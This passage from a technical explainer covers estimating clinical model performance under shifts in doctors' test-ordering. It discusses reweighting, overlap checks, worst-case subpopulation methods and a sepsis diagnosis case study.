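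The change can also differ between groups. Between the two hospitals in the example, δ is 0.81 for sick patients and 1.68 for healthy ones, so the odds of being tested are multiplied by 2.25 for the sick and 5.3 for the healthy. An evaluator can change the patients' ages at the same time, but the weights for the two changes are multiplied together, which usually reduces the effective sample size further.

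### When the calculation describes a real change of policy

The formula produces an answer for any change, including one that could not happen. With *Z* empty, the 8% estimate describes a second hospital where 185 patients have the disease instead of 100. Ordering more tests does not make anyone ill, so the estimate does not represent a policy that a hospital could adopt. Thams and colleagues make the same point about age. If an evaluator changes testing among the sick and the healthy but leaves age out of *Z*, the reweighted patients may be older or younger, although a new testing policy would not alter anyone's age.

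The evaluator can read the result as the effect of a real policy change only if *Z* accounts for every common cause of the decision and its consequences. For example, a doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell, and patients who look unwell may also have more abnormal results. If nobody recorded how the patient looked, the estimated effect of the policy will wrongly include part of the effect of looking unwell.

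Not every missing variable causes this problem. For example, doctors may order fewer tests when the laboratory is busy. If the laboratory's workload is unrelated to the patients' health or their results, an evaluator can safely leave it out.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria describe a hidden common cause in a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospital departments differ in equipment and procedures, which affect the text, orientation and colouring of an image. If a patient's department is not recorded, a model can learn a link between image style and pneumonia that comes from the departments. An evaluator who reweights the cases to make one style more common could also give more weight to patients from the departments that use it. The estimate would then mix the effect of new equipment with the effect of different patients.

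A randomised trial avoids hidden common causes because it assigns the intervention at random. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, use such trials to evaluate clinical models. An intervention can prevent the outcome that a model predicted, so evaluators usually test the model only on the control group. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the treatment group to resemble patients who received no intervention, and use both groups. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, this picked the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. But hospitals rarely decide at random who gets a blood test, so an evaluator of testing policies usually has to rely on the recorded reasons for testing.

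Even if *Z* includes every common cause, other parts of the process might change along with the policy. In the hospitals that Rhee and colleagues studied, the share of patients who received one group of powerful antibiotics rose from 27.7% to 40.4% over the same four years. Antibiotic use was already rising, and the study found no clear effect of the new rule on it. An evaluator who changed only lactate testing in the 2013 records would have missed this increase, which could matter for a model that uses treatments as inputs.

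*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists similar assumptions for applying a medical study's results to other people. Among them, people with the same treatment and recorded characteristics must have the same outcomes in both populations, and outcomes must be measured the same way in both. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently would violate this assumption even if their patients were identical.

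Records can also change when nothing has happened to the patients or doctors. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested reweighting on a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They simulated a real change in behaviour, with more inactive users, and a data fault that set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. They measured the error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

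| What changed | Error if the evaluator assumes no change | Error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Records wrongly showed zero activity | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting was very accurate when users' behaviour had changed, but with the data fault it was less accurate than assuming no change. In the old records, users with zero activity really were inactive, and many of them cancelled. After the fault, many users with a recorded zero were still listening to music. Reweighting gave more weight to the old inactive users, who did not represent these listeners.

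An evaluator can test the effect of a fault like this by introducing it into the old labelled records and running the model on them again, but must first know that it is a fault. In *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis*, the share of sepsis hospitalisations with no lactate status available rose from 32.9% in 2018 to 50.4% in 2025. Either less testing or a failure to transfer results into the database would produce this pattern. Someone who knows how the hospitals order tests and store results would have to find out which it was before choosing a method.

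### Kinds of case that the records do not contain

Reweighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case in the new setting also occurs in the evaluation data. This is why emergency-department records cannot show how a model will behave in intensive care. An event that never occurs in the emergency department has an old probability of zero, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, and collecting records from more emergency patients would not change that.

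*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) distinguishes this structural lack of overlap from a practical one, in which a kind of case is possible but rare or absent in a particular sample. A hospital may have a rule against giving a test to children, or it may have tested very few children last year. A larger sample could solve only the practical problem. The evaluator may not be able to tell from the data alone which problem it is, and so should ask the hospital.

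The effective sample size can be high even when overlap is missing. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are children and none of them had the test. An evaluator wants to know what would happen if doctors tested half the children and treated adults as before. Each untested child gets a weight of 0.5 and each adult a weight of 1. The effective sample size is 900² / 850, or about 953, although the data contain nothing about the 100 children who would now have the test. The missing overlap shows up in the sum of the weights, which is 900 when it should be about 1,000. Some software rescales the weights to the expected total, which would hide this shortfall, so the evaluator should check the sum before rescaling.

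A simple way to check overlap is to plot the estimated probability of being tested separately for tested and untested patients. *Three Routes to One Answer* recommends showing this plot and reporting the share of patients outside a range chosen in advance. In its example of 1,566 people, the estimated probabilities run from 4.4% to 75.9%, and both groups appear across most of that range. The plot shows only practical overlap, and a poorly fitted model of the probabilities can make overlap look worse than it is.

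Knowing which patients lack overlap is more useful. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) uses regression trees, which repeatedly divide patients by characteristics such as age until the patients within each group have similar probabilities of receiving a treatment or test. The evaluator then looks for groups whose probability falls below a limit. One proposed limit is 5 / (√*n* × ln *n*), where *n* is the number of patients. For 1,000 patients this is 2.3%, so the healthy patients at the first hospital, 3.3% of whom had the test, would only just pass.

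*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) produces short rules that a doctor can read. One set of rules describes which patients occur in the data, and another describes which of those patients have a reasonable chance of receiving each treatment. The researchers tried the rules with a medical practitioner and found that keeping the two sets separate made the rules easier to interpret.

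Some decisions, such as the dose of a drug, have more than two options. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) calculates the share of patients for whom a proposed dose falls outside the range that the data support for similar patients. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, check, for each patient, how well the data support a stated change of policy. Their results can also help a researcher choose a change that the data support better.

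If a few cases have very large weights, the evaluator can cap them, but this changes the estimate. In the two-hospital example, capping the weight of tested healthy patients at 3, down from 4.67, would lower the estimated error rate from 15% to 10%. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* advises researchers to find out which patients produce the extreme weights and report how much the results depend on the cap.

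Another remedy is to restrict the estimate to patients for whom overlap is adequate. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tried this after effective sample sizes fell sharply in a clinical prediction study. The restriction helped with predictions one year ahead, but most of the problem remained at five years. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) warns that every weighting method it covers needs some overlap, and that there is nothing to estimate without it. A restricted estimate does not cover the excluded patients, so the evaluator should state who they are. A hospital that plans to use the model on those patients needs new data about them, but not necessarily about everyone else.

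### Who should choose the change

A developer could make a model look safe by testing only changes it withstands. Thams and colleagues warn that even a correctly calculated result can give false confidence if the stated changes leave out something important in the real world. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria let the user, who may be an outside reviewer, choose which change to test.

A reviewer will rarely know enough to make this choice alone. Doctors and laboratory staff know why their hospital orders tests and what might change, and they can spot combinations that make no sense. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) estimates what would happen if doctors switched rheumatoid arthritis patients to a new treatment more often. It recommends checking whether the altered probabilities make clinical sense for each group of patients, partly because a large increase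 can violate the overlap assumption.

It makes sense for clinical staff to propose the changes and for a reviewer independent of the developer to settle the list before anyone sees the results. The reviewer also needs to decide how large the changes should be, and should include both increases and decreases. In a simulated example from Thams and colleagues, a small increase in testing slightly improved a diagnostic model's performance, while a larger increase made it worse. A decrease reduced performance more than an increase of the same size, so a developer who evaluated only a small increase would have missed both problems.

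## Finding the part of the data where the model does worst

Reweighting requires a new testing rate for every kind of patient, and an evaluator may not know what those rates will be at the next hospital. The method that Subbaswamy and colleagues published in 2021 needs only a limit on how much the rates can change. It searches for the change within that limit that raises the model's expected loss the most. If the model still performs acceptably after that change, it will do so after any other change within the limit.

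The evaluator sets the limit by choosing a retained fraction, the share of the evaluation data to keep. The method then keeps the cases with the highest expected loss, up to that share. These cases are the worst-case subpopulation. With a retained fraction of 1, the method keeps all the data. As the fraction shrinks, the subpopulation can differ more from the full data.

This is a special case of reweighting. The method gives each case it keeps a weight of 1/*r*, where *r* is the retained fraction, and each case it drops a weight of zero. The fraction therefore limits how much doctors' behaviour can change. If *r* is one half, no decision can become more than twice as common among patients of a given kind, so doctors who test 20% of young patients could come to test at most 40% of them.

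### Selecting cases by expected loss

Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients. If the method selected the 5% of cases with the highest recorded losses, it would select only the model's mistakes and give an error rate of 100%. It would give the same result for any other model with a 5% error rate. The selected cases would also be unrealistic, since no hospital treats only the patients that a model gets wrong.

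The method avoids this by looking only at *W* and *Z*, the mutable and immutable variables. For each combination of the two, it uses the model's expected loss:

μ(*W*, *Z*) = E[ℓ | *W*, *Z*].

For example, if *Z* contains age, sex and sepsis status, all 70-year-old men with sepsis who had the test share one expected loss, even though the model is right about only some of them.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, the preprint of the 2021 paper, define the worst-case loss as the largest possible value of

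(1/*r*) × E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) × μ(*W*, *Z*)],

where *h* is the share of each kind of case that the method keeps, from 0 to 1. They add the constraint that

E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) | *Z* = *z*] = *r* for every value *z*.

Because of this constraint, the method must keep the same share of patients at every value of *Z*. If *Z* is age and the retained fraction is one half, it keeps half the young patients and half the old. It can choose which patients to keep within each age group, but it cannot change the mix of ages.

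In this invented example, half the patients are young and half are old. Doctors test 20% of the young and 40% of the old, and the model does worse on tested patients. Its average loss over all patients is 0.16. The last two columns show which patients the method keeps when the retained fraction is one half, as shares of the original patients.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Expected loss | Kept, with age fixed | Kept, with age free to change |
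|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, tested | 10% | 0.30 | 10% | 10% |
| Young, not tested | 40% | 0.05 | 15% | 0% |
| Old, tested | 20% | 0.40 | 20% | 20% |
| Old, not tested | 30% | 0.10 | 5% | 20% |

With age fixed, the method selects every tested patient and fills the remaining places in each age group with untested ones. The loss is 0.15 among the selected young patients and 0.34 among the selected old patients, for an average of 0.245.

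When age is allowed to change, the method ranks all patients together. It fills all the remaining places with untested old patients because the model does worse on them than on untested young ones. The loss rises to 0.26, and 80% of the selected patients are now old.

In both versions, 60% of the remaining patients had the test, up from 30%. But only the version with age fixed isolates the effect of the change in testing.

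### The cut-off

The method can find the worst subset by ranking the cases by expected loss and keeping those above a cut-off, so it does not have to try every possible subset. When *Z* must stay fixed, each kind of patient needs its own cut-off, η(*Z*), so that the method keeps the same share of each kind.

This cut-off is a conditional quantile, the 1 − *r* quantile of expected loss among patients with the same *Z*, where *r* is the retained fraction. When *r* is 0.2, 80% of those patients have an expected loss at or below the cut-off.

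The cut-off leads to an equivalent formula, which mathematicians call the dual form. It replaces the search over subsets with a search over cut-offs:

worst-case loss = the minimum over η of E[(μ(*W*, *Z*) − η(*Z*))₊ / *r* + η(*Z*)].

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so only cases above the cut-off contribute to the first term. The cut-off that gives the minimum is the conditional quantile.

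In the example with age fixed, the cut-off is 0.05 for the young and 0.10 for the old. Among the young, 20% exceed the cut-off by 0.25, which gives 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.15. Among the old, 40% exceed it by 0.30, which gives 0.4 × 0.30 / 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.34. These are the same losses as before.

If *Z* is empty, there is only one cut-off, and the formula becomes the conditional value at risk. Investors use it to measure a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes.

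### Estimating the worst-case loss from records

An evaluator never sees an expected loss. The records contain one actual loss per patient, and there may be only a few patients, or none, with exactly the same age, sex and history. The evaluator therefore has to estimate both the expected losses and the cut-offs. The 2021 algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the evaluation data at random into several groups, called folds, and set one aside.
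2. On the other folds, fit a model that predicts the loss from *W* and *Z*.
3. On those same folds, fit a second model that predicts the cut-off from *Z*. This is quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile instead of an average.
4. In the fold set aside, select the cases whose predicted loss exceeds their predicted cut-off.
5. Repeat this for each fold and average the formula below over all cases.

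(μ̂ − η̂)₊ / *r* + η̂ + *h* × (ℓ − μ̂) / *r*.

Here μ̂ is the predicted loss, η̂ is the predicted cut-off, ℓ is the actual loss, and *h* is 1 for a selected case and 0 for any other. The first two terms are the dual form with predictions in place of the true values. On their own they would give a plug-in estimate, which the last term corrects.

A plug-in estimate is biased because the method looks for extremes, where predictions are least reliable. Machine learning models usually smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which pulls unusually high losses towards the average and can make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high. If a few patients of a rare kind had high losses by chance, the fitted model may predict high losses for that kind, and the method will then select those patients and report a weakness that isn't real.

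Suppose the fitted model in the example predicts a loss of 0.34 for tested old patients, when the true figure is 0.40. The plug-in estimate of the worst-case loss is then 0.221 instead of 0.245. These patients make up 20% of the data and their actual losses average 0.06 more than predicted, so the correction adds 0.2 × 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.024, which brings the estimate back to 0.245.

When exactly the right share of cases passes the cut-off, the predicted losses cancel out of the formula, and the estimate is the average actual loss of the selected cases. The predictions then affect the estimate only through which cases the method selects. Setting a fold aside also helps keep selection and scoring separate, because the losses used to calculate the score are not used to select the cases.

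The method may still select some of the wrong patients. Most of these mistakes occur close to the cut-off, where patients have nearly the same expected loss, so swapping one for another makes little difference.

Test orders cause a further difficulty because an order has only two values, so many patients can have the same expected loss. In the example, 80% of the young patients have an expected loss exactly at the cut-off. A rule that selected only those above it would keep 20% of the young patients instead of 50%. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each expected loss. This changes the worst-case loss by at most the largest number that can be added, which was 0.00001 in their experiment.

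### What the statistical guarantee covers

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their estimator is root-N consistent, which means that its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of cases. Quadrupling the number of cases therefore halves the error, as it does for an ordinary average.

Flexible machine learning models often learn more slowly than this. The theorem still holds, provided the largest errors in the predicted losses and cut-offs shrink faster than *N* to the power −1/3. At exactly that rate, halving the error would take eight times as many cases. The theorem also assumes that there are no ties at the cut-off and that extreme losses are not too common. Under these conditions, the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution in large samples, so the evaluator can calculate a confidence interval in the usual way.

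The interval widens as the retained fraction *r* shrinks, because fewer cases determine the result. If the retained cases have equal weight, the effective sample size is *r* × *N*, so 10,000 cases with a retained fraction of 0.21 give an effective sample size of 2,100. If the model is wrong for 2% of the selected patients, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for the full data. Uncertainty about the cut-off can widen the interval further.

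Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, argue that the 2021 proof of the guarantee is incorrect because it treats the cut-off as a separate fitted quantity without properly correcting for errors in it. Their own estimator instead finds the best cut-off on the held-out cases.

A small error in the cut-off changes the 2021 estimate in proportion to 1 − *s*/*r*, where *s* is the share of cases above the cut-off. If there are no ties, *s* equals *r* at the correct cut-off, so a small error has almost no effect. The 2021 appendix relies on this fact. This criticism therefore seems to weaken the written proof more than the estimator, although a poorly fitted cut-off could still cause a noticeable error.

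The 2024 estimator is also not a direct replacement, because it lets the distribution of all the chosen variables change together. In the age example, it could produce 0.26 but not 0.245.

In theory, the worst-case loss never falls as the retained fraction shrinks, but its estimate may. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), which applies the same kind of correction to the effects of medical treatments, notes that the corrected estimate need not move steadily in one direction. An evaluator who sees the estimated loss fall at a smaller fraction should suspect noise in the estimate.

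Confidence intervals do not account for the choice of *W*, *Z* and the retained fraction. Thams and colleagues object that the worst change may be one that no hospital would make.

### The sepsis experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on models that diagnose sepsis. Their data came from 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at one hospital, Hospital A, where 2.1% of encounters involved sepsis. They set aside 10,000 patients as evaluation data and used the rest to train two models.

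Both models used age, sex, vital signs, white blood cell count, lactate and markers for missing laboratory results. Lactate was missing for 89% of patients, so its marker indicated whether a doctor had ordered the test.

The classical model was an ordinary random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The robust model was also a random forest, but each training case had a weight of one divided by the estimated probability of its test order, given the patient's sepsis status, age and sex. This weighting makes test orders roughly unrelated to sepsis in the training data, so the robust model is less likely to treat an order as a sign of the disease.

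For the evaluation, *W* was whether doctors ordered the tests, and *Z* was sepsis status, age and sex. The loss was 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a correct one. The researchers set the safety limit at the accuracy of a rule that always predicts "no sepsis", which is correct for 97.9% of patients.

To make the retained fraction easier to interpret, the researchers converted it into the highest testing rate it allows. About 1,100 of the 10,000 evaluation patients had the test. If the method keeps 2,100 patients, including everyone who was tested, the testing rate rises from 11% to about 52%. The true maximum is slightly lower, because the method must keep the same share of every kind of patient. After consulting experts, the researchers took 50% as the highest plausible testing rate, which corresponds to a retained fraction of 0.21.

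The robust model stayed above the safety limit down to this fraction. The classical model fell below it at retained fractions under 0.35, where doctors could be testing up to about 31% of patients. On this measure, a reviewer could accept the robust model for any plausible change in testing but would have to restrict the classical one.

The classical model became less accurate as testing increased. Since 97.9% of the patients did not have sepsis, nearly all the additional tests would go to people without it. The change that harms this model is therefore indiscriminate testing, as it was for the crude model in the earlier two-hospital example.

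The researchers then let test orders, age, sex and sepsis status change together. Both models fell below the limit after even minor shifts, and their worst-case accuracies were almost identical. A reviewer who ran only this search would have rejected both models and missed the advantage of the robust one.

However, that rejection would have been too harsh, because the rule that always answers "no sepsis" also gets worse when the share of patients with sepsis can change. When half the patients are retained, its worst-case accuracy is 95.8%, since all the sepsis patients can be in that half. A model could therefore score below 97.9% in this search and still do better than the rule that set the limit.

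For a clinical comparison, the researchers also calculated each evaluation patient's qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Using qSOFA is a more realistic alternative than never diagnosing sepsis, since a hospital that rejected both models might well use it.

qSOFA needs no laboratory test, so a real change in test ordering would not affect its accuracy. An evaluator can therefore use qSOFA to check the choice of *Z*. If its accuracy changes in the worst-case subpopulation, the search has changed something besides doctors' testing habits. For example, doctors may order lactate when a patient is breathing fast. Breathing rate was not in *Z*, so a search that keeps more tested patients may also keep more who breathe fast.

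### The comparison with Hospital B

Subbaswamy and colleagues had data on 96,574 encounters at a second hospital, Hospital B. Its doctors ordered lactate tests for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. Women made up 39% of patients at Hospital B and 42% at Hospital A, while sepsis rates were 2.8% and 2.1%. The two hospitals had similar age distributions, and white blood cell counts were missing about equally often.

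The researchers looked up the retained fraction that would reproduce Hospital B's testing rate. This fraction is 0.39 in the published version and 0.47 in the preprint. The researchers expected the classical model's accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the worst-case accuracy at that fraction. When they ran the model on Hospital B's patients, its accuracy was almost equal to this worst-case estimate.

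This result is encouraging because the estimate used no patient records from Hospital B. But the researchers knew Hospital B's testing rate when they chose which point on the curve to compare, so the result supports only a forecast of how accurate the model could be if testing rose to 23%. An evaluator who did not know the rate would have had to consider every rate up to the plausible maximum of 50%, and would have reported a lower worst-case accuracy.

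The two retained fractions also allow different amounts of change. At 0.47, testing can become at most 2.13 times as common, rising from 11% to about 23%. At 0.39, it can rise to at most about 28%. The actual testing rate under the worst change can be below these limits, because that change need not increase testing for every kind of patient. Still, the worst-case accuracy is lower at the smaller fraction, so the choice of fraction affects how close the match appears.

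The theory also doesn't guarantee a close match. The method estimates the lowest accuracy that a change of a given size could cause, and most changes of that size should do less harm. Hospital B may have been near the worst case because its doctors ordered additional tests mostly for healthy patients, which is also the change that most harms the classical model. At a hospital that increased testing more selectively, accuracy could have been much higher than the same estimate, which would still be correct as a worst case.

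Other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to the result. Sepsis was a third more common at Hospital B, but the method assumes that its frequency stays fixed. Missing every additional case would add 0.7 percentage points to a model's error rate, which is large compared with the 2.1% error rate of the rule that never diagnoses sepsis.

Accuracy is a poor measure for a disease this rare. A model that catches every case of sepsis but wrongly flags 3% of other patients is less accurate than one that never raises an alarm. Because *Z* included sepsis status, the share of patients with sepsis stayed at 2.1% throughout the main search, so missed cases could never account for more than 2.1 percentage points of error. The search was therefore much better at finding false alarms. The method works with other losses, so an evaluator could weight a missed case as heavily as, say, 20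 false alarms.

The evaluation data also included few patients with sepsis. About 210 of the 10,000 patients would have it, and at a retained fraction of 0.21, only about 44 of them would remain. An evaluator would need more sepsis patients to estimate how many cases the model misses, even if the overall accuracy estimate looked precise.

Finally, both hospitals belong to the same network, so they probably share more equipment, software and procedures than unrelated hospitals do. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because staff there measure vital signs differently, which changes how the measurements relate to sepsis. A search over test orders would not reveal this problem.

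One pair of hospitals cannot show how often the estimates are right. A stronger test would use many unrelated hospitals, including some with less testing than Hospital A. The researchers would choose the retained fraction for each hospital before seeing the model's results there.

### Later extensions

Estimating performance without any data from the new setting is still difficult. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it as generally harder than evaluation with at least some test data.

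Li and colleagues provide further evidence with models that identify land use, such as the type of building, from satellite images. They compared four models on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, then checked them on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. On the older images, the models were right 59% to 61% of the time, and a standard comparison of average loss would have favoured DenseNet IRM. The worst-case search instead favoured a model based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

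| Model | Average loss, older images | Average loss, later images | Average loss, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The CLIP-based model did best on the later images, as the search had suggested. Its advantage over DenseNet IRM was small on average but large for Africa, where all four models were least accurate. This is the result to hope for from a method that looks for weak spots. But earlier research had found that CLIP-based models handle such changes well, and the study compared only four models on one dataset. This comparison shows that the method can help to choose between models, which is easier than predicting how accurate one of them will be.

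Li and colleagues examined models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from the records of 4,788 patients. On the worst-case 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well as three more complicated models, even on the worst-case subpopulations. A hospital could therefore choose the simpler model without predicting much worse for these patients, but none of the four models predicts their doses well.

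Some patients are hard for any model to assess, so a high loss does not always mean that the model is at fault. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) addresses a related problem in training by applying the conditional value at risk only to the part of the error linked to differences between environments, so that the method does not favour an environment merely because its outcomes are noisy. In an evaluation, one could subtract a good comparison model's loss from each patient's loss before the search, which would then look for patients whom another model could have served better.

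*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for the smallest change to the data that worsens a model's performance by a stated amount. Its method also covers corrupted data, which a search that only keeps or drops existing cases cannot represent.

Once records from a second setting exist, an evaluator can look for groups for which the model actually did worse there. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) provides statistical tests for such groups and for possible causes of the decline. One of these tests, for a changed mix of cases, still requires the cases in the two settings to overlap, so the evaluator may have to leave out kinds of patients who appear only in the new setting.

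The Python package afisp can automatically find the subset of a chosen size on which a model performs worst. Describing the patients in that subset in terms a doctor would recognise is a separate task.

An evaluator who finds a weak group can examine it with measures other than accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients on accuracy, AUROC, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). It uses a stricter standard of significance when it makes many comparisons, because some groups will look worse by chance. If a search picked out a group because the model did badly on it, the evaluator should also confirm the result on patients not used in the search.

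## Deciding how large a change to test

A worst-case search needs a limit on how much conditions may change, and a badly chosen limit can make the result useless. Thams and colleagues show this with a simulated clinic where half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and sick patients tend to have higher test results. The model classifies every untested patient as healthy and uses the test result to classify the others. It is correct for 75% of patients.

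Suppose an evaluator keeps the share of sick patients fixed and searches for the 20% of the data on which the model performs worst. In that subset, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, and the model's accuracy falls to 16%. No clinic would order tests this way, so this result is not a reason to reject the model.

The problem begins when the search still keeps a much larger fraction of patients. Of every 100 sick patients, 73 have a test and 27 do not. If the search keeps 50 of the 100, it starts with the 27 untested patients, whom the model always gets wrong, and adds 23 tested ones, so the testing rate among the sick is 46%. Of every 100 healthy patients, 27 have a test. The model does worse on these, so the search keeps all 27 and adds 23 untested ones, and the testing rate among the healthy is 54%. Doctors in this subpopulation already test the healthy more often than the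 sick. The two middle rows of the table apply the same calculation to the probabilities in the example.

| Retained fraction | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all the data) | 73% | 27% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 34% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 16% |

In the sepsis experiment, the researchers converted the retained fraction into a maximum testing rate, but this does not rule out absurd changes. In the crude model from the two-hospital example, doctors at the first hospital test 80% of the sick and 3.3% of the healthy. In the worst case at a retained fraction of 0.21, they test 5% of the sick and 16% of the healthy. The overall testing rate rises only from 11% to 15%, which looks harmless even though doctors have almost stopped testing sick patients.

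This matters less for the sepsis experiment's results because so few of its patients had sepsis, but it would matter much more for a common disease.

### Limiting the change itself

Thams and colleagues propose that the evaluator describe the change with a few numbers and set limits on them. As in the earlier reweighting examples, the evaluator adds δ to the log-odds of an event, such as a doctor ordering a test. A parametric robustness set contains every distribution that a permitted δ can produce. The evaluator then searches the set for the worst distribution.

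The log-odds scale makes it easier to compare changes in the probabilities of rare and common events. Adding ten percentage points to a probability of 60% is a modest change, but adding them to a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the event about a thousand times as likely. A δ of 0.88, which earlier raised 60% to 78%, raises 1 in 10,000 only to about 2.4 in 10,000.

Few doctors could say what value of δ is plausible, but they may know how much testing rates vary. Thams and colleagues prove that if the same δ applies to everyone, each achievable overall testing rate corresponds to exactly one δ. A computer can therefore find the δ that produces a given rate by trial and error.

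The earlier δ of 0.88 for a rise in testing from 11% to 23% assumed that every patient has the same chance of a test. But at the first hospital in the two-hospital example, where patients differ, reaching 23% takes a δ of about 1.63. Most sick patients there already have the test, so most of the increase has to come from healthy patients, who start from a very low rate. With this δ, doctors would test 95% of the sick and 15% of the healthy, and the crude model's error rate would be 13.9%. This is close to the true error rate of 15% at the second hospital, even though a single δ ignores that the real change was larger for healthy patients than for sick ones.

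The evaluator can also use separate values for different groups and tighten the limits in stages, as Thams and colleagues do for their simulated clinic.

| What the evaluator permits | Worst change found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, separately for the sick and the healthy | Doctors test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any general change, plus an extra change of up to 1 in the log-odds for the sick | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
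| The same δ for everyone, with testing falling by at most 20 percentage points | Testing falls from 50% to 30% | 69% |

The model and the data are the same in all three rows, so the choice of limits accounts for the whole difference between 16% and 69%. Thams and colleagues suggest showing medical experts the worst change and the model's accuracy under it after each round, then tightening the limits if the change is unrealistic. The experts should see only the testing rates until they have agreed on the limits, so that a developer can't keep tightening them until the model passes.

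Limits on the size of the change can also show whether a simpler, safer model is worth using. In another simulation, Thams and colleagues compared a diagnostic model that used age and test data with one that used age alone. For any δ between −1.5 and 1.5, the full model's worst loss was lower than the age-only model's loss. The age-only model did better only when testing fell substantially, so a hospital that considers such a fall unlikely has good reason to use the full model.

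### Searching within the limit

For any given δ, the evaluator can estimate the loss by reweighting. If *p* is a patient's original probability of having the test, the patient's weight, which statisticians call the density ratio, is

*w* = exp(δ × *O*) / [1 + *p* × (exp(δ) − 1)],

where *O* is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise. With *p* = 11% and δ = 0.88, this gives the earlier weights of 2.09 for tested patients and 0.865 for untested ones. No finite δ can make an impossible event possible.

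Finding the worst δ is harder than evaluating a given δ. If a change involves many groups or features, each may have its own δ, and the loss can have many peaks across combinations of these values. A search that only moves toward higher loss may stop at a peak that isn't the highest, and in general no known method can find the highest one quickly.

Reweighted estimates also become very noisy when shifts are large, as in the earlier example of older patients. In a similar example from Thams and colleagues, increasing the shift from one standard deviation to two multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 73. A search for the highest loss tends to pick values of δ where noise has made the estimate too high.

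Their alternative is to approximate the loss with a curve that has only a slope and a bend:

loss after the change ≈ current loss + δ × *S*₁ + ½ × δ² × *S*₂.

For a test order, the slope *S*₁ is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*d* over the patients, where *d* is the difference in expected loss between tested and untested patients of the same kind. The bend *S*₂ is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*d*. The evaluator can compute both from the original data without reweighting. With several δs, the formula uses a slope for each and a bend for each pair. If the limit is on the sum of the squared δs, efficient algorithms can find the maximum of this approximation.

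The accuracy of the approximation is easy to check with the earlier example, in which 11% of patients are tested and the model is wrong about 20% of tested patients and 5% of untested ones. The slope is 0.11 × 0.89 × 0.15, or about 0.0147, and the bend is 0.78 times that, or about 0.0115.

| New testing rate | δ | Exact error rate | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.88 | 8.45% | 8.39% |
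| 50% | 2.09 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| 90% | 4.29 | 18.5% | 23.5% |

The last figure is impossible, since this model's error rate cannot exceed 20% even if doctors test everyone. The approximation fails because it assumes the bend stays the same, while a real testing rate levels off as it nears 100%. Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation's error. The limit grows with the square of δ and with how much the bend changes between the old and new distributions.

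### The test on artificial faces

Thams and colleagues used the experiment with artificial faces mentioned earlier to compare the two ways of searching. They trained an image generator on photographs of celebrities to produce new faces with chosen features. They used 12,000 generated images to train the gender classifier and 1,000 others to look for harmful shifts. Each of the 31 δs corresponded to a combination of a feature and a kind of face, such as baldness among older women. The researchers limited the square root of the sum of the squared δs to 2.

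The model's true accuracy was measured on new images generated for each shift that a search selected. Over 100 repetitions, the shifts found with the approximation lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for those found with reweighting. The approximation led to the more harmful shift in 96% of repetitions and took an average of 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

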